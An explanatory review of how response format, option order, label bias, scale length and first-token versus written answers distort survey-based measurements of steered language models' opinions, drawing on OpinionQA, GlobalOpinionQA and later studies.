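# How answer format affects survey measurements of steered language model opinions

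## How are the opinions of steered models measured?

A language model is a program that continues text, and companies train the ones behind chatbots to answer questions, including ones that ask for an opinion. In the early 2020s, researchers began using public opinion surveys to measure the opinions in those answers. They give the model a multiple-choice question that a polling organisation has already asked thousands of people, then compare the model's answers with theirs.

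Many of these studies also steer the model. *Steering* is any method that moves a model's answers toward a specified group, persona or value. The simplest kind is *persona prompting*, where the prompt tells the model whom to answer as. Researchers can also put examples of the group's answers in the prompt, fine-tune the model (train it further) on text from the group, or change its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. *Steerability* is how far a model's answers move toward the target when it is steered. *Opinion alignment* is how closely the model's distribution of answers matches a human group's.

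Both quantities depend on the *response format*, which covers everything about how the researcher requests and records an answer, apart from the content of the question. If changing the format alone shifts the measured opinion, that shift is a *format artifact*. Format artifacts can arise at many steps, and the easiest way to find them is to follow a single question through the whole procedure.

### One question, from the poll to the model

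In April 2017 Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked people how much various things contribute to gun violence, including the ease with which people can legally obtain guns. For this item, Pew's *Wave 25 March & Wave 26 April Combined Final Topline* (2017) reports that 30 percent chose "a great deal", 29 percent "a fair amount", 27 percent "not too much" and 13 percent "not at all". Under half a percent gave no answer. The respondents belong to the American Trends Panel, which Pew's *What is the American Trends Panel (ATP)?* describes as an online panel of more than 10,000 randomly selected adults.

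In Pew Research Center's *America's Complex Relationship With Guns*, 76 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans, including people who lean toward each party, chose one of the top two answers to this item. Axios' *Where Americans agree and disagree on gun control* (2017) used the same Pew data and reported that 43 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans chose "a great deal," one of those two answers.

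In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) included this item in OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 questions from 15 American Trends Panel surveys fielded between 2017 and 2021. For each question they computed the distribution of human answers, overall and for 60 demographic groups, using Pew's weights to correct for sampling bias. Pew had asked the gun item as one line in a list under a shared introduction. Because the model would see it alone, they edited it slightly to make it a self-contained question. Below it they listed the four options in Pew's order, lettered A to D, followed by "E. Refused" and then "Answer:".

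The steering text goes in front of all this. Santurkar and colleagues wrote three versions, here for a Democrat:

- QA: an earlier multiple-choice question about party, in Pew's wording, with the Democrat option already filled in as the answer.
- BIO: a one-sentence self-description in which the speaker says they consider themselves a Democrat.
- PORTRAY: an instruction to answer as if one considered oneself a Democrat.

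Before a language model emits a token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Santurkar and colleagues use the *first-token probability* method, which takes the logarithms of the probabilities for the option letters instead of having the model write an answer. Their published example uses text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, steered toward Democrats. Its log probabilities for A to D are −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8. Exponentiating these values and dividing each result by the total gives the model's "opinion distribution" of 55 percent "a great deal", 45 percent "a fair amount" and practically nothing for the other two options.

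That rule leaves the refusal option out of the sum, and Santurkar and colleagues compared refusal rates with the human ones separately. It also ignores any probability on tokens other than the option letters. The share of probability on the listed answers varied by model, with an average of at least 30 percent. They considered this reasonable, though a model's most likely reply could still have been something other than a letter. The companies' interfaces returned only the top 100 or top 10 tokens, so when a letter was missing from the list, the researchers used an upper bound in place of its true probability.

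### From two distributions to one score

The simplest way to compare the model's distribution $P$ with the human distribution $H$ is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{TV}(P,H)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}|P_i-H_i|$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) averages it over questions and groups, so a lower average is better.

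Total variation ignores the order of the options, and Santurkar and colleagues rejected it for that reason. Suppose every human answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and a model that always answers "not at all" are then equally wrong. They used the *Wasserstein distance* (WD), which counts how far along the scale probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. With the $N$ options numbered 1 to $N$, and $F(k)$ standing for the share of answers at option $k$ or below,

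$$\text{WD}(P,H)=\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}|F_P(k)-F_H(k)|$$

The largest possible value is $N-1$, when all the humans sit at one end and the model at the other. Dividing by that and subtracting from 1 gives the alignment score for one question:

$$A = 1-\frac{\text{WD}}{N-1}$$

The published score is the mean of $A$ over all questions, and 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose a group's answers on a four-point scale are split 10/20/40/30 percent, and a model always picks option 3. Turning the group's answers into the model's means moving 10 percent up two steps, 20 percent up one step, and the 30 percent on option 4 down one step. The Wasserstein distance is therefore 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7, and the alignment score is 1 − 0.7/3, or 0.767. The total variation distance is half of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.3, which is 0.6.

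For the same group, a model that instead spreads its answers evenly, with 25 percent on each option, has a Wasserstein distance of 0.4, an alignment score of 0.867 and a total variation distance of 0.2. Its answers contain no information about the group, yet it scores better than the model that found the group's most popular answer. Meister and colleagues found the same pattern in real survey data with two baselines that involve no model. Equal shares for every option gave a mean total variation distance of 0.363, while putting everything on the group's most common answer gave 0.712. So an alignment score of 0.85 may sound impressive but mean very little unless it is compared with a baseline.

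The gun item can go through the same arithmetic. Against the whole American public, the steered text-davinci-003 gets an alignment score of about 0.74 and a total variation distance of about 0.40. Against Democrats, its actual target, the published percentages give a total variation distance of about 0.24 and an alignment score somewhere between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on how the remaining 24 percent of Democrats divide between "not too much" and "not at all". (This is rough. Pew's party figures include leaners, and OpinionQA's Democrats are only those who picked that label.)

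The numbering of the options is a choice, and it makes the step from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" equal to the step from "not too much" to "not at all". When the last option was a hedge such as "neither", Santurkar and colleagues gave it the mean value of the others.

### What OpinionQA found about steering

For the steerability test, Santurkar and colleagues picked 500 contentious questions on which their target groups often disagree. They steered models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs toward 22 groups, among them Republicans, Southerners, Hindus and people earning under $30,000. The score for a model $m$ and a group $G$ was

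$$S_m^G=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\;\max_{c\,\in\,\{\text{QA, BIO, PORTRAY}\}} A\big(P_m(q;c),\,H_G(q)\big)$$

In words: for each question, keep whichever of the three prompts brought the model closest to the group, then average.

This score measures alignment after steering, so a model that already answered like a liberal before steering will score well for liberals even if steering doesn't change its answers. Measuring the change requires subtracting the unsteered alignment, and Santurkar and colleagues did plot the steered and unsteered alignments against each other. The maximum also makes the score a best case, because picking the best prompt for each question requires the human answers that the model is supposed to approximate.

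Even under these conditions, the gains were modest. Every model except ada, the smallest, generally moved somewhat closer to the groups' opinions. Steering tended to raise alignment by a similar amount for all groups, so a model that matched some groups better than others before steering still did afterwards.

Those models are history now. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, applied the same alignment formula to newer ones, using 144 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Their targets were countries, and they read each opinion from a *verbalized distribution*, meaning percentages for each option that the model writes out. With English prompts they got these scores:

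| Model and target | Unsteered | Persona prompt | Persona prompt plus five examples of the country's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, China | 0.835 | 0.895 | 0.900 |
| GPT-5, Germany | 0.883 | 0.913 | 0.898 |
| DeepSeek-R1, China | 0.817 | 0.863 | 0.888 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Germany | 0.854 | 0.888 | 0.858 |

Persona prompting helped in all four rows. The output format, the questions and the kind of target all changed along with the models, so we can't tell from these numbers whether newer models steer better.

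Reward models, which score candidate replies during the training of other models, seem to respond worse to steering. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested them on OpinionQA with demographic prompts and found that most did better without steering. It measures steerability differently, as the standard deviation of alignment across steering prompts, so a model that moves away from its targets would also score high.

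### GlobalOpinionQA and steering by language

OpinionQA covers only the United States. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built a cross-national counterpart, GlobalOpinionQA, in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. It has 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They put the questions to one Anthropic model and again measured the probability it gave each answer option. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and ignores the order of the options.

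Without steering, the model's answers were most similar to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the prompt asked how someone from a named country would respond, the answers became most similar to those of respondents in that country. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages.

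Liu and colleagues later reported nearly the opposite, that switching the prompt to the target country's language improved alignment in over 82 percent of their 240 combinations of model, country and steering method. Compared with Durmus and colleagues, they used newer models, the World Values Survey's own translations of its questions instead of a language model's, and written percentages instead of probabilities. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

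### The choices a researcher makes

Models can also be steered by fine-tuning. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared persona prompting of phi-3, a model from 2024, with OpinionGPT, a set of models fine-tuned on Reddit posts from particular groups. For each question, they collected 500 *written answers*, the options a model names in its generated text. Studies also differ in how they measure the distance between answer distributions. *Mind the Gap* (2026), on Asian public opinion, uses three measures, and *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a composite that is half Wasserstein and half Jensen-Shannon.

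Here is the full run of decisions between a question and a score, with OpinionQA's choice beside a different one from the literature.

| Decision | OpinionQA's steerability test | A different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 on which the groups often disagree | All 2,556 in GlobalOpinionQA (Durmus and colleagues) |
| Steering | Best of three persona prompts per question | Fine-tuning on a group's own posts (Williams and colleagues) |
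| Options | Lettered, in the survey's order | No options, open-ended reply (*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*) |
| Output | First-token probabilities | Written percentages (Liu and colleagues) |
| Replies that fit no option | Left out of the distribution | Marked invalid, like a human non-response (Williams and colleagues) |
| Human reference | Weighted answers of a US group | Share of a country's respondents (Durmus and colleagues) |
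| Distance | Wasserstein, divided by $N-1$ | Total variation (Meister and colleagues) |
| Summary | Mean alignment after steering | Spread of alignment across prompts (*Reward Model Perspectives*) |

Most rows involve further decisions that aren't shown, such as the order of the options. A model may change its answer when the same options are reordered.

### Describing a model, or simulating people

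Which choices are right depends on what the score is for, and the literature mixes two purposes.

One purpose of measurement is to describe the opinions a model will express to its users, with or without a persona. Human survey data then show whose answers the model's answers resemble. Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset a probe and warn against treating it as a benchmark to optimise, since matching some groups perfectly would mean matching racist views. For a description like this, the question format should resemble real use, and people rarely give a chatbot a list of lettered options. If the model would normally decline to answer, the measurement should record that. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether alignment under multiple choice carries over to open-ended conversation. Durmus and colleagues add that the surveys were not designed for language models, which limits what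 the answers can establish.

The other purpose is to simulate human respondents, for instance to pilot a questionnaire before paying for a real sample. The best format for this is the one that comes closest to the human distribution on questions where that distribution is known. Refusals are treated as missing data. Researchers can ask the model for a group's percentages if that is all they need, but they often need more. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) sampled 100 World Values Survey respondents to simulate individually, which requires an answer for each person. A simulated sample should also reproduce the correlations between answers, such as whether people who value family also respect authority. Williams and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models came closer than persona prompting to the human distributions on individual questions.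 Persona prompting did slightly better on the correlations between questions, but neither method reproduced them accurately.

One result from GlobalOpinionQA means different things depending on whether a researcher wants to describe the model or simulate people. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. Without steering, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 percent. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, it gave 73.9 percent, though only about 31 percent of actual Russian respondents chose that answer. A researcher describing the model would report the 73.9 percent as a stereotype that users may meet whenever they bring up Russia. A researcher simulating Russians would treat it as an error of about 43 points and a reason to try another format.

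## How much do option order, labels and scales matter?

A model may pick the first of several lettered options because of what the option says, its place at the top of the list, or the letter "A". An *order effect* is a change in the chosen answer when the same options appear in another order. *Label bias* is a preference for an option's letter or number, whatever the option says. Many experiments reverse or shuffle the answer texts but leave the letters in alphabetical order, so the top option is always "A" and the experiment measures both effects together.

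To separate them, a researcher has to move the letters too. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) did this with census questions. Its example is an item on a person's sex, which has four possible layouts. Three imaginary, very simple models would answer it as follows.

| Layout | Always takes the first option | Always takes "A" | Always answers "Male" |
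|---|---|---|---|
| A. Male, B. Female | Male | Male | Male |
| A. Female, B. Male | Female | Female | Male |
| B. Male, A. Female | Male | Female | Male |
| B. Female, A. Male | Female | Male | Male |

The top two layouts alone can't distinguish a model that picks the first option from one that picks "A", but the bottom two can. Across all four layouts, a model with neither bias picks the first option half the time and also picks "A" half the time. Picking the first option more often than that is position bias, and picking "A" more often is label bias.

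### Census questions and the letter "A"

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey to 43 unsteered models. The models, all since superseded, ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and included GPT-2, Llama 3 and GPT-4. As in OpinionQA, the answers came from first-token probabilities.

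For a question with $k$ options, they averaged the model's choices over the possible orders of the answer texts and computed

$$\text{A-bias}=P(\text{"A"})-\frac{1}{k}$$

On a two-option question, a model that gives "A" an average probability of 80 percent has an A-bias of 0.3, because 80 percent is 30 points above an even split. Every model tested had substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give the same letter every time. GPT-2 could seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too many men, depending on which answer came first.

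"A" always came first in that experiment. The follow-up, on unsteered open models such as GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA, varied the letters and positions independently. Label bias and position bias were both statistically significant on most questions, and label bias was more common. Position bias shrank more as models got larger, while label bias remained common at every size.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that models favor "A" because it is often the first word in English sentences. To test this, they replaced the label "B" with "I", which starts sentences even more often, and the small models then preferred "I". They also tried labels that are about equally frequent in English, such as R, S and N. This reduced label bias somewhat but substantially increased position bias.

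They then averaged each model's answers over all the orders, or a sample of them when there were too many. Base models, which are trained only to continue text, spread their answers almost evenly across the options on every question. They did so even when human answers were lopsided, such as on whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, varied more between questions but generally stayed closer to an even spread than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

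Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated the tests on opinion questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, so the findings aren't limited to questions about things a model doesn't have, such as a sex or health insurance. They left out OpenAI's models because of the cost. A model's alignment with a group mostly depended on how evenly the group's answers were spread. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models aligned best with lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Within their categories, these are the groups whose answers are closest to an even spread. A steerability score that measures alignment after steering could also depend on how evenly a group's answers are spread, although Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues didn't steer any model.

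### Are the biases human-like?

People are sensitive to format too, and in written surveys they tend to favour options near the top of the list. If models did the same, the order effect might be useful for simulating human respondents.

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on nine unsteered models, again historical ones. They took opinion questions from OpinionQA, changed each in a way known to shift human answers, and sampled 50 written answers per version. Among other changes, they reversed the options of 271 questions and added or removed the middle option of 126 scales. Without a middle option, people who would have chosen it tend to move to the mild answers on either side.

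The table gives the average change in percentage points. Positive numbers are in the human direction, and an asterisk marks a change that is not statistically significant.

| Model | Reversed options | No middle option |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.9 | 1.1* |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1 | 12.2 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | −9.8 | 20.1 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | −9.3 | 21.3 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | −0.5* | 26.5 |
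| Solar (instruction-tuned Llama 2 70B) | −9.7 | 17.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.7* | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | −11.1 | 2.0* |

When the options were reversed, the three base models shifted in the same direction as humans, while four of the six other models shifted significantly in the opposite direction. But the top option was still labeled "A", so the base models' apparent preference for the top of the list may just be A-bias, a preference for the letter itself. That would not be human-like, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found A-bias even when "A" was not at the top.

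Six of the nine models reacted to the missing middle option as people do, so the length of a scale can affect the answers models give. Scale length also affects the alignment score directly, because the formula divides by the number of steps on the scale. If every human picks one option and the model always picks the one next to it, the score is 0.67 on a four-point scale and 0.75 on a five-point scale.

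As a control, Tjuatja and colleagues added typos and scrambled letters, which earlier research had found don't affect people's answers. Every model's answers changed significantly in at least some of these tests. When a typo test significantly affected both a Llama 2 base model and its chat version, the effect was on average 81 percent larger in the chat version. So a model whose answers shift in the same direction as people's after one change may just be sensitive to changes in general.

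*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes their test of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. It points out that the test covered only 176 questions and used wordings like "wouldn't you agree", which themselves influence people's answers.

Later work by Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, instead concluded that the biases are human-like. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes a 2025 study, apparently this one, which varied the phrasing of World Values Survey questions and answers across multiple models and found significant sensitivity that mirrored human response biases. That summary does not mention steering. The disagreement matters when models are used to simulate people, because a human-like bias could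 be an advantage there. But any shift caused by the format, even a human-like one, is an error when the goal is to describe a model's own opinions.

### Order effects in steered models

The best evidence on steered models comes from Williams and colleagues' comparison of persona prompting and fine-tuning. Both methods used the same small model, phi-3-mini, with fewer than 4 billion parameters. The researchers listed numbered options in the prompt and told the model to copy out one of them, number and text. They flipped the scale for half the samples, then converted all answers back to the original scale, from 0 for the first option to 1 for the last, and averaged them. Here are five of their ten groups.

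| Group | Persona prompt: original | Flipped | Shift | Fine-tuned: original | Flipped | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Conservatives | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Germans | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Middle East | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Older people | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

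(Some shifts differ by 0.01 from the columns because of rounding.)

Across all ten groups, the shift averages about 0.20 with either steering method. The shift is toward options later in the list, the opposite of a bias toward option A, so no fixed correction will work for all models. Williams and colleagues don't report whether the option numbers moved with the answer texts, so part of the shift may be label bias.

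The Wasserstein distance between two sets of answers is at least as large as the difference between their means, when both are divided by the length of the scale. A steered model's answers in the two orders are therefore at least 0.20 apart on average. The average distance between the steered models and the human groups was 0.219 for persona prompting and 0.198 for fine-tuning. Flipping the scale therefore moves a model's answers about as far as the distance that remains between the model and the people it is supposed to represent.

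Flipping the option order also changes comparisons between groups. With persona prompting, the liberal mean is 0.04 above the conservative mean in the original order and 0.01 below it in the flipped order. The fine-tuned models' means range from 0.45 to 0.56 in the original order. Averaging each model's two orders narrows the range to roughly 0.39 to 0.43. So most of the apparent difference between the groups in the original order comes from how strongly each fine-tuned model favours later options.

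Order doesn't necessarily matter more than steering on a given question. The means combine questions whose scales run in different directions, so real differences between groups partly cancel out, while a preference for later options accumulates because it shifts every answer the same way.

Williams and colleagues attribute the order effect to the underlying model rather than to the persona prompts or the fine-tuning. The persona-prompting results fit this explanation, since the shift stays between 0.17 and 0.23. The fine-tuned models fit it less well, because their shifts range from 0.13 to 0.30, which suggests that fine-tuning at least changes the size of the effect. Williams and colleagues also suggest that the effect may be so strong partly because phi-3-mini is small. This is plausible because position bias shrank with model size in the census experiments, so a frontier model of 2026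 may not show a shift of 0.20.

Their main results use each order half the time, so the order effect partly cancels in their published scores. In a study that uses only one order, the effect doesn't cancel.

### Other formats and numeric scales

Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, varied other parts of the format. They tested five open models with 41 personas, from "a biologist" to "a Republican", in 48 settings. The settings combined four wordings of the persona instruction, four question formats and three temperatures, which control how random the sampling is. The questions mostly test knowledge and reasoning and are scored on accuracy, so the results bear on opinions only indirectly.

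Question format generally caused more instability than persona wording or temperature. For Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, accuracy differed by an average of only 1.6 percentage points between two settings. Yet of the questions a persona answered correctly in at least one setting, it answered only about 47 percent correctly in all 48 settings. A single miss is enough to fail this test, and some misses come from random sampling. Still, a stable average alignment score in opinion research could also hide many changed answers.

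For quantities such as probabilities, the researcher must also decide which numbers to offer. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) steered a model to answer as individual respondents in a European survey of people over 50. One example question asks for the chances of living to a given age and offers only multiples of 10 from 0 to 100, so a respondent who would have said 75 has to choose 70 or 80.

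Some odd uses of a scale come from the steering prompt rather than the answer format. Garzón and colleagues compared two persona prompts for the same people. One had seven demographic facts, and the other added the person's answers to the rest of the survey, for a total of about 175 items. With demographics alone, answers to subjective questions clustered around the population average. With the fuller prompt they spread out more, although extreme answers were still too rare. The prompts differed only in the information about the person, so the extra clustering came from the shorter prompt's lack of detail and not from the scale.

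### What averaging over orders repairs

The usual remedy for an order effect is to ask the question with the options in every order and average the answers. The numbers below illustrate the effect of averaging in a model with two options. They are not estimates from any study.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers "agree" rather than "disagree". Its log-odds are

$$z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

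Suppose steering moves the log-odds of "agree" from −1 to +1, where 0 means a probability of 50 percent. Suppose also that position adds 2 when "agree" is in the place the model favours and subtracts 2 when it is in the other.

| | Before steering | After steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position effect | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| "Agree" in the favoured place | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| "Agree" in the other place | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
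| Average of the two probabilities | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Average of the two log-odds, converted back | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

The true change is 0.46, but the change measured with each fixed order is less than half of that. When "agree" is in the position the model favours, the model already chooses it 73 percent of the time before steering, which leaves little room for an increase. When "agree" is in the other position, the model starts out choosing it almost never, and the same increase in log-odds adds little probability.

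Averaging the probabilities removes the offset, in the sense that a model with no real preference gets exactly 0.5, but it doesn't remove the compression. The unsteered model scores 0.39 instead of its true 0.27, and steering still seems to have an effect of only 0.22.

This can make a model look better aligned than it is. Suppose the target group splits evenly between the two answers. The unsteered model's total variation distance from the group would be 0.23 without the position effect, but it is 0.11 with the position effect and averaged probabilities. The distance falls because averaging two opposite distortions gives a result closer to an even split, even though the model's opinion is no closer to the group's.

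Averaging the log-odds recovers the true values, because the position effect $b$ cancels:

$$\frac{(z+b)+(z-b)}{2}=z$$

This works even if steering changes $b$, as long as the effect is equal and opposite in the two orders. Averaged probabilities, however, can change when only the position effect does. If steering leaves the real log-odds at −1 but reduces the position effect from 2 to 0, the averaged probability falls from 0.39 to 0.27, which looks like a 12-point change of opinion. The uneven shifts among the fine-tuned phi-3 models make this a practical concern.

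Using a single option order can make steering look much weaker or much stronger than it is, depending on where the model's opinion started. If steering moves the log-odds of agreeing from +1 to +3, the true change in probability is 0.22. The measured change is 0.04 with "agree" in the position the model favours and 0.46 with it in the other position. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders gives 0.25.

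A strong position effect also makes a model look more certain than it is. With "agree" in the favoured place, a model with no preference would choose it 88 percent of the time. This may explain why, in the order test by Tjuatja and colleagues, the 7B and 13B Llama 2 base models shifted most on the questions where they had seemed most certain, with correlations of −0.85 and −0.78 between uncertainty and the size of the shift. People tend to shift least on questions where they are confident.

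All of this assumes that the position effect is additive in log-odds, which may not be true. If the model instead ignored the content half the time and took the first option, averaging the log-odds would recover a change of only 0.32 out of the true 0.46. The order experiments above don't establish which description is more accurate.

Log-odds are infinite when a model gives the same answer every time. In Williams and colleagues' persona-prompted runs, this happened on between 6 and 17 of the 193 questions, depending on the group. Researchers who have only written answers would need a rule for such cases, and the rule they chose would affect the result.

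When a question has two options and the letters stay fixed, asking it in both orders cancels order effects and label bias together, because each answer appears once as "A" and once as "B". On longer scales, reversing the order doesn't cancel a model's preference for the middle or the ends of a list. On a four-point scale, for example, the two middle options stay in the middle and the other two stay at the ends. Fully shuffling the options would balance out this preference, but "not too much" might then come before "a great deal", and the model would no longer be answering on an ordered scale.

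## Do first-token probabilities match written answers?

The census experiments, like OpinionQA, read a model's answers from first-token probabilities, before the model had written anything. Liu and colleagues call this standard practice, and *Speak vs. Know* (2026) still lists it as one of the two main ways to get a distribution of opinions from a language model. The method needs only a single computation to get the probability of every option. But it assumes that the model would open its reply with an option letter and that this letter would be its answer. Chat models often open with something else, and sometimes the letter does not match the answer they write.

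### Why the first token can mislead

Suppose a chat model is answering a two-option question, and its first-token probabilities are 0.80 for "Sure", 0.17 for "I", 0.02 for "A" and 0.01 for "B". The researcher counts only "A" and "B", so after rescaling they record 67 percent for A and 33 percent for B. These figures describe only the 3 percent of replies that would open with "A" or "B". The other 97 percent would open with "Sure" or "I", as in "Sure! I would choose B" or "I don't have personal opinions".

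More generally, let $m$ be the total probability on the letters and $F$ the distribution the researcher reads from them. Let $R$ be the distribution of answers in replies that open any other way, with refusal as one of the possible answers. If a reply that opens with a letter always means that letter, the distribution of written answers is

$$W = mF+(1-m)R,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{TV}(W,F)=(1-m)\,\text{TV}(R,F)$$

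First-token probabilities match written answers if the model nearly always opens with a letter, or if its other replies give the same answers. When $m$ is 0.3, the lowest average share reported for OpinionQA, the two can differ under the formula by a total variation distance of up to 0.70.

The formula also fails when the first token matches an option label but isn't meant as an answer. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) call this "misinterpretation" in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. In their example, "A possible answer could be C", "A" is a valid label but is used as an article.

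### Mismatch rates on OpinionQA

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two readings disagree. They tested six older chat models without steering them: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. They took 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA and asked each one in ten random option orders. They included "Refused" among the options and, unlike Santurkar and colleagues, counted its letter in the first-token reading.

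They also varied how strictly the prompt asked for a letter:

- Low: select one of the listed options.
- Medium: select one and give only a single letter.
- High: select one and start the answer with a single letter.
- Example: select one, following a dummy question that ends in "Answer: C".

An annotator labelled 2,070 written answers from five of the models, and a second annotator reviewed the labels. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model on 80 percent of these answers, and it classified 99 percent of the rest correctly. A simple search for a letter followed by a period got only 55 percent right, so a careless method of coding written answers can itself introduce errors.

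For Llama 2 7B, the most probable letter differed from the written answer in up to 66.2 percent of cases. The rate fell with model size, to 13.3 percent for Llama 2 70B, and the Mistral models generally had lower rates than the Llama models. Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch in every model except the newer Mistral 7B, but didn't eliminate it.

Refusals explain much of the mismatch between first-token probabilities and written answers. Llama 2 7B refused up to 51.4 percent of the questions, whereas Llama 2 70B refused fewer than 10 percent. But a considerable share of the mismatches did not involve refusals. In some of these, the model wrote a different option from the one its first-token probabilities favoured.

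The example prompt produced more mismatches than the high-constraint prompt in five of the six models. With the example prompt, Llama 2 70B's first-token reading was "C" about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32.1 percent under the high-constraint prompt, while its written answers were spread more evenly. Changing the example to "Answer: A/B/C" moved both the first-token readings and the written answers toward A and B.

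This could matter for steering because OpinionQA's QA prompt steers a model with an earlier question that already has its answer filled in, including the letter. The model might copy that letter instead of adopting the group's opinion. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, but a researcher could check by moving the party option in the earlier question to another letter.

### Which reading is more stable?

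Wang and colleagues measured stability across the ten option orders with entropy, which is 0 when a model always gives the same answer and rises as its answers spread out. Under the low-constraint prompt, Llama 2 7B scored 1.19 on first-token answers and 0.41 on written ones. Written answers were more stable overall in five of the six models. The sixth, Mixtral, scored 0.52 on first-token answers and 0.68 on written ones.

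Those tests changed only the order of the options. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), also changed the wording by adding typos and swapping letters or words. It tested four unsteered chat models, also historical, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The table gives the entropies for typos and reordered options.

| Model | Mismatch rate | Typos: first token | Typos: written | Reordered: first token | Reordered: written |
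|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.56 |

In the models where first-token and written answers usually matched, the two were about equally stable. In the other three models, the written answers were clearly more stable. Adding the options "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know" changed the first-token answer on up to nearly 70 percent of questions in the Llama and Gemma models.

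*Look at the Text* also tested PriDe, a method that estimates a model's preference for each letter and removes it from the first-token probabilities. In the two models with mismatch rates above 50 percent, the written answers still had less position bias than the corrected probabilities. This makes sense because removing a preference for "A" can't recover an answer that the letter probabilities don't contain.

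Stability alone doesn't show that written answers are better. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in MMLU's "Moral Scenarios" category, so its written answers scored as having no position bias. Refusals probably account for some of its stability on OpinionQA too. Accuracy is stronger evidence, at least for knowledge questions. Gemma 7B got 50.8 percent of MMLU questions right when judged by its written answers and 30.2 percent when judged by its first-token probabilities. Opinion questions have no correct answers, so accuracy can't be measured on them.

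### Newer models and steered models

The problem persisted in the next generation of models, but its size varied widely between them. Cappelletti and colleagues tested unsteered chat models, mostly from 2024, on knowledge and reasoning questions. Gemma 2 9B scored only 33.9 percent on MMLU when its answers were read from the first token. Adding an explicit instruction to the prompt raised this to 70.2 percent, so most of the original errors came from the format rather than a lack of knowledge. Ministral 8B scored 62.1 percent without the instruction.

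A model's first token may mostly reflect its writing style. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that Gemma 4 31B puts nearly all its probability on one first token, yet forcing it to start with a different likely token barely changed how often it reached the correct answer. These weren't opinion questions, and the model wasn't steered. But if a model this predictable starts with a word instead of an answer letter, very little probability is left for the letters, and small changes in it could produce large changes in the recorded opinion.

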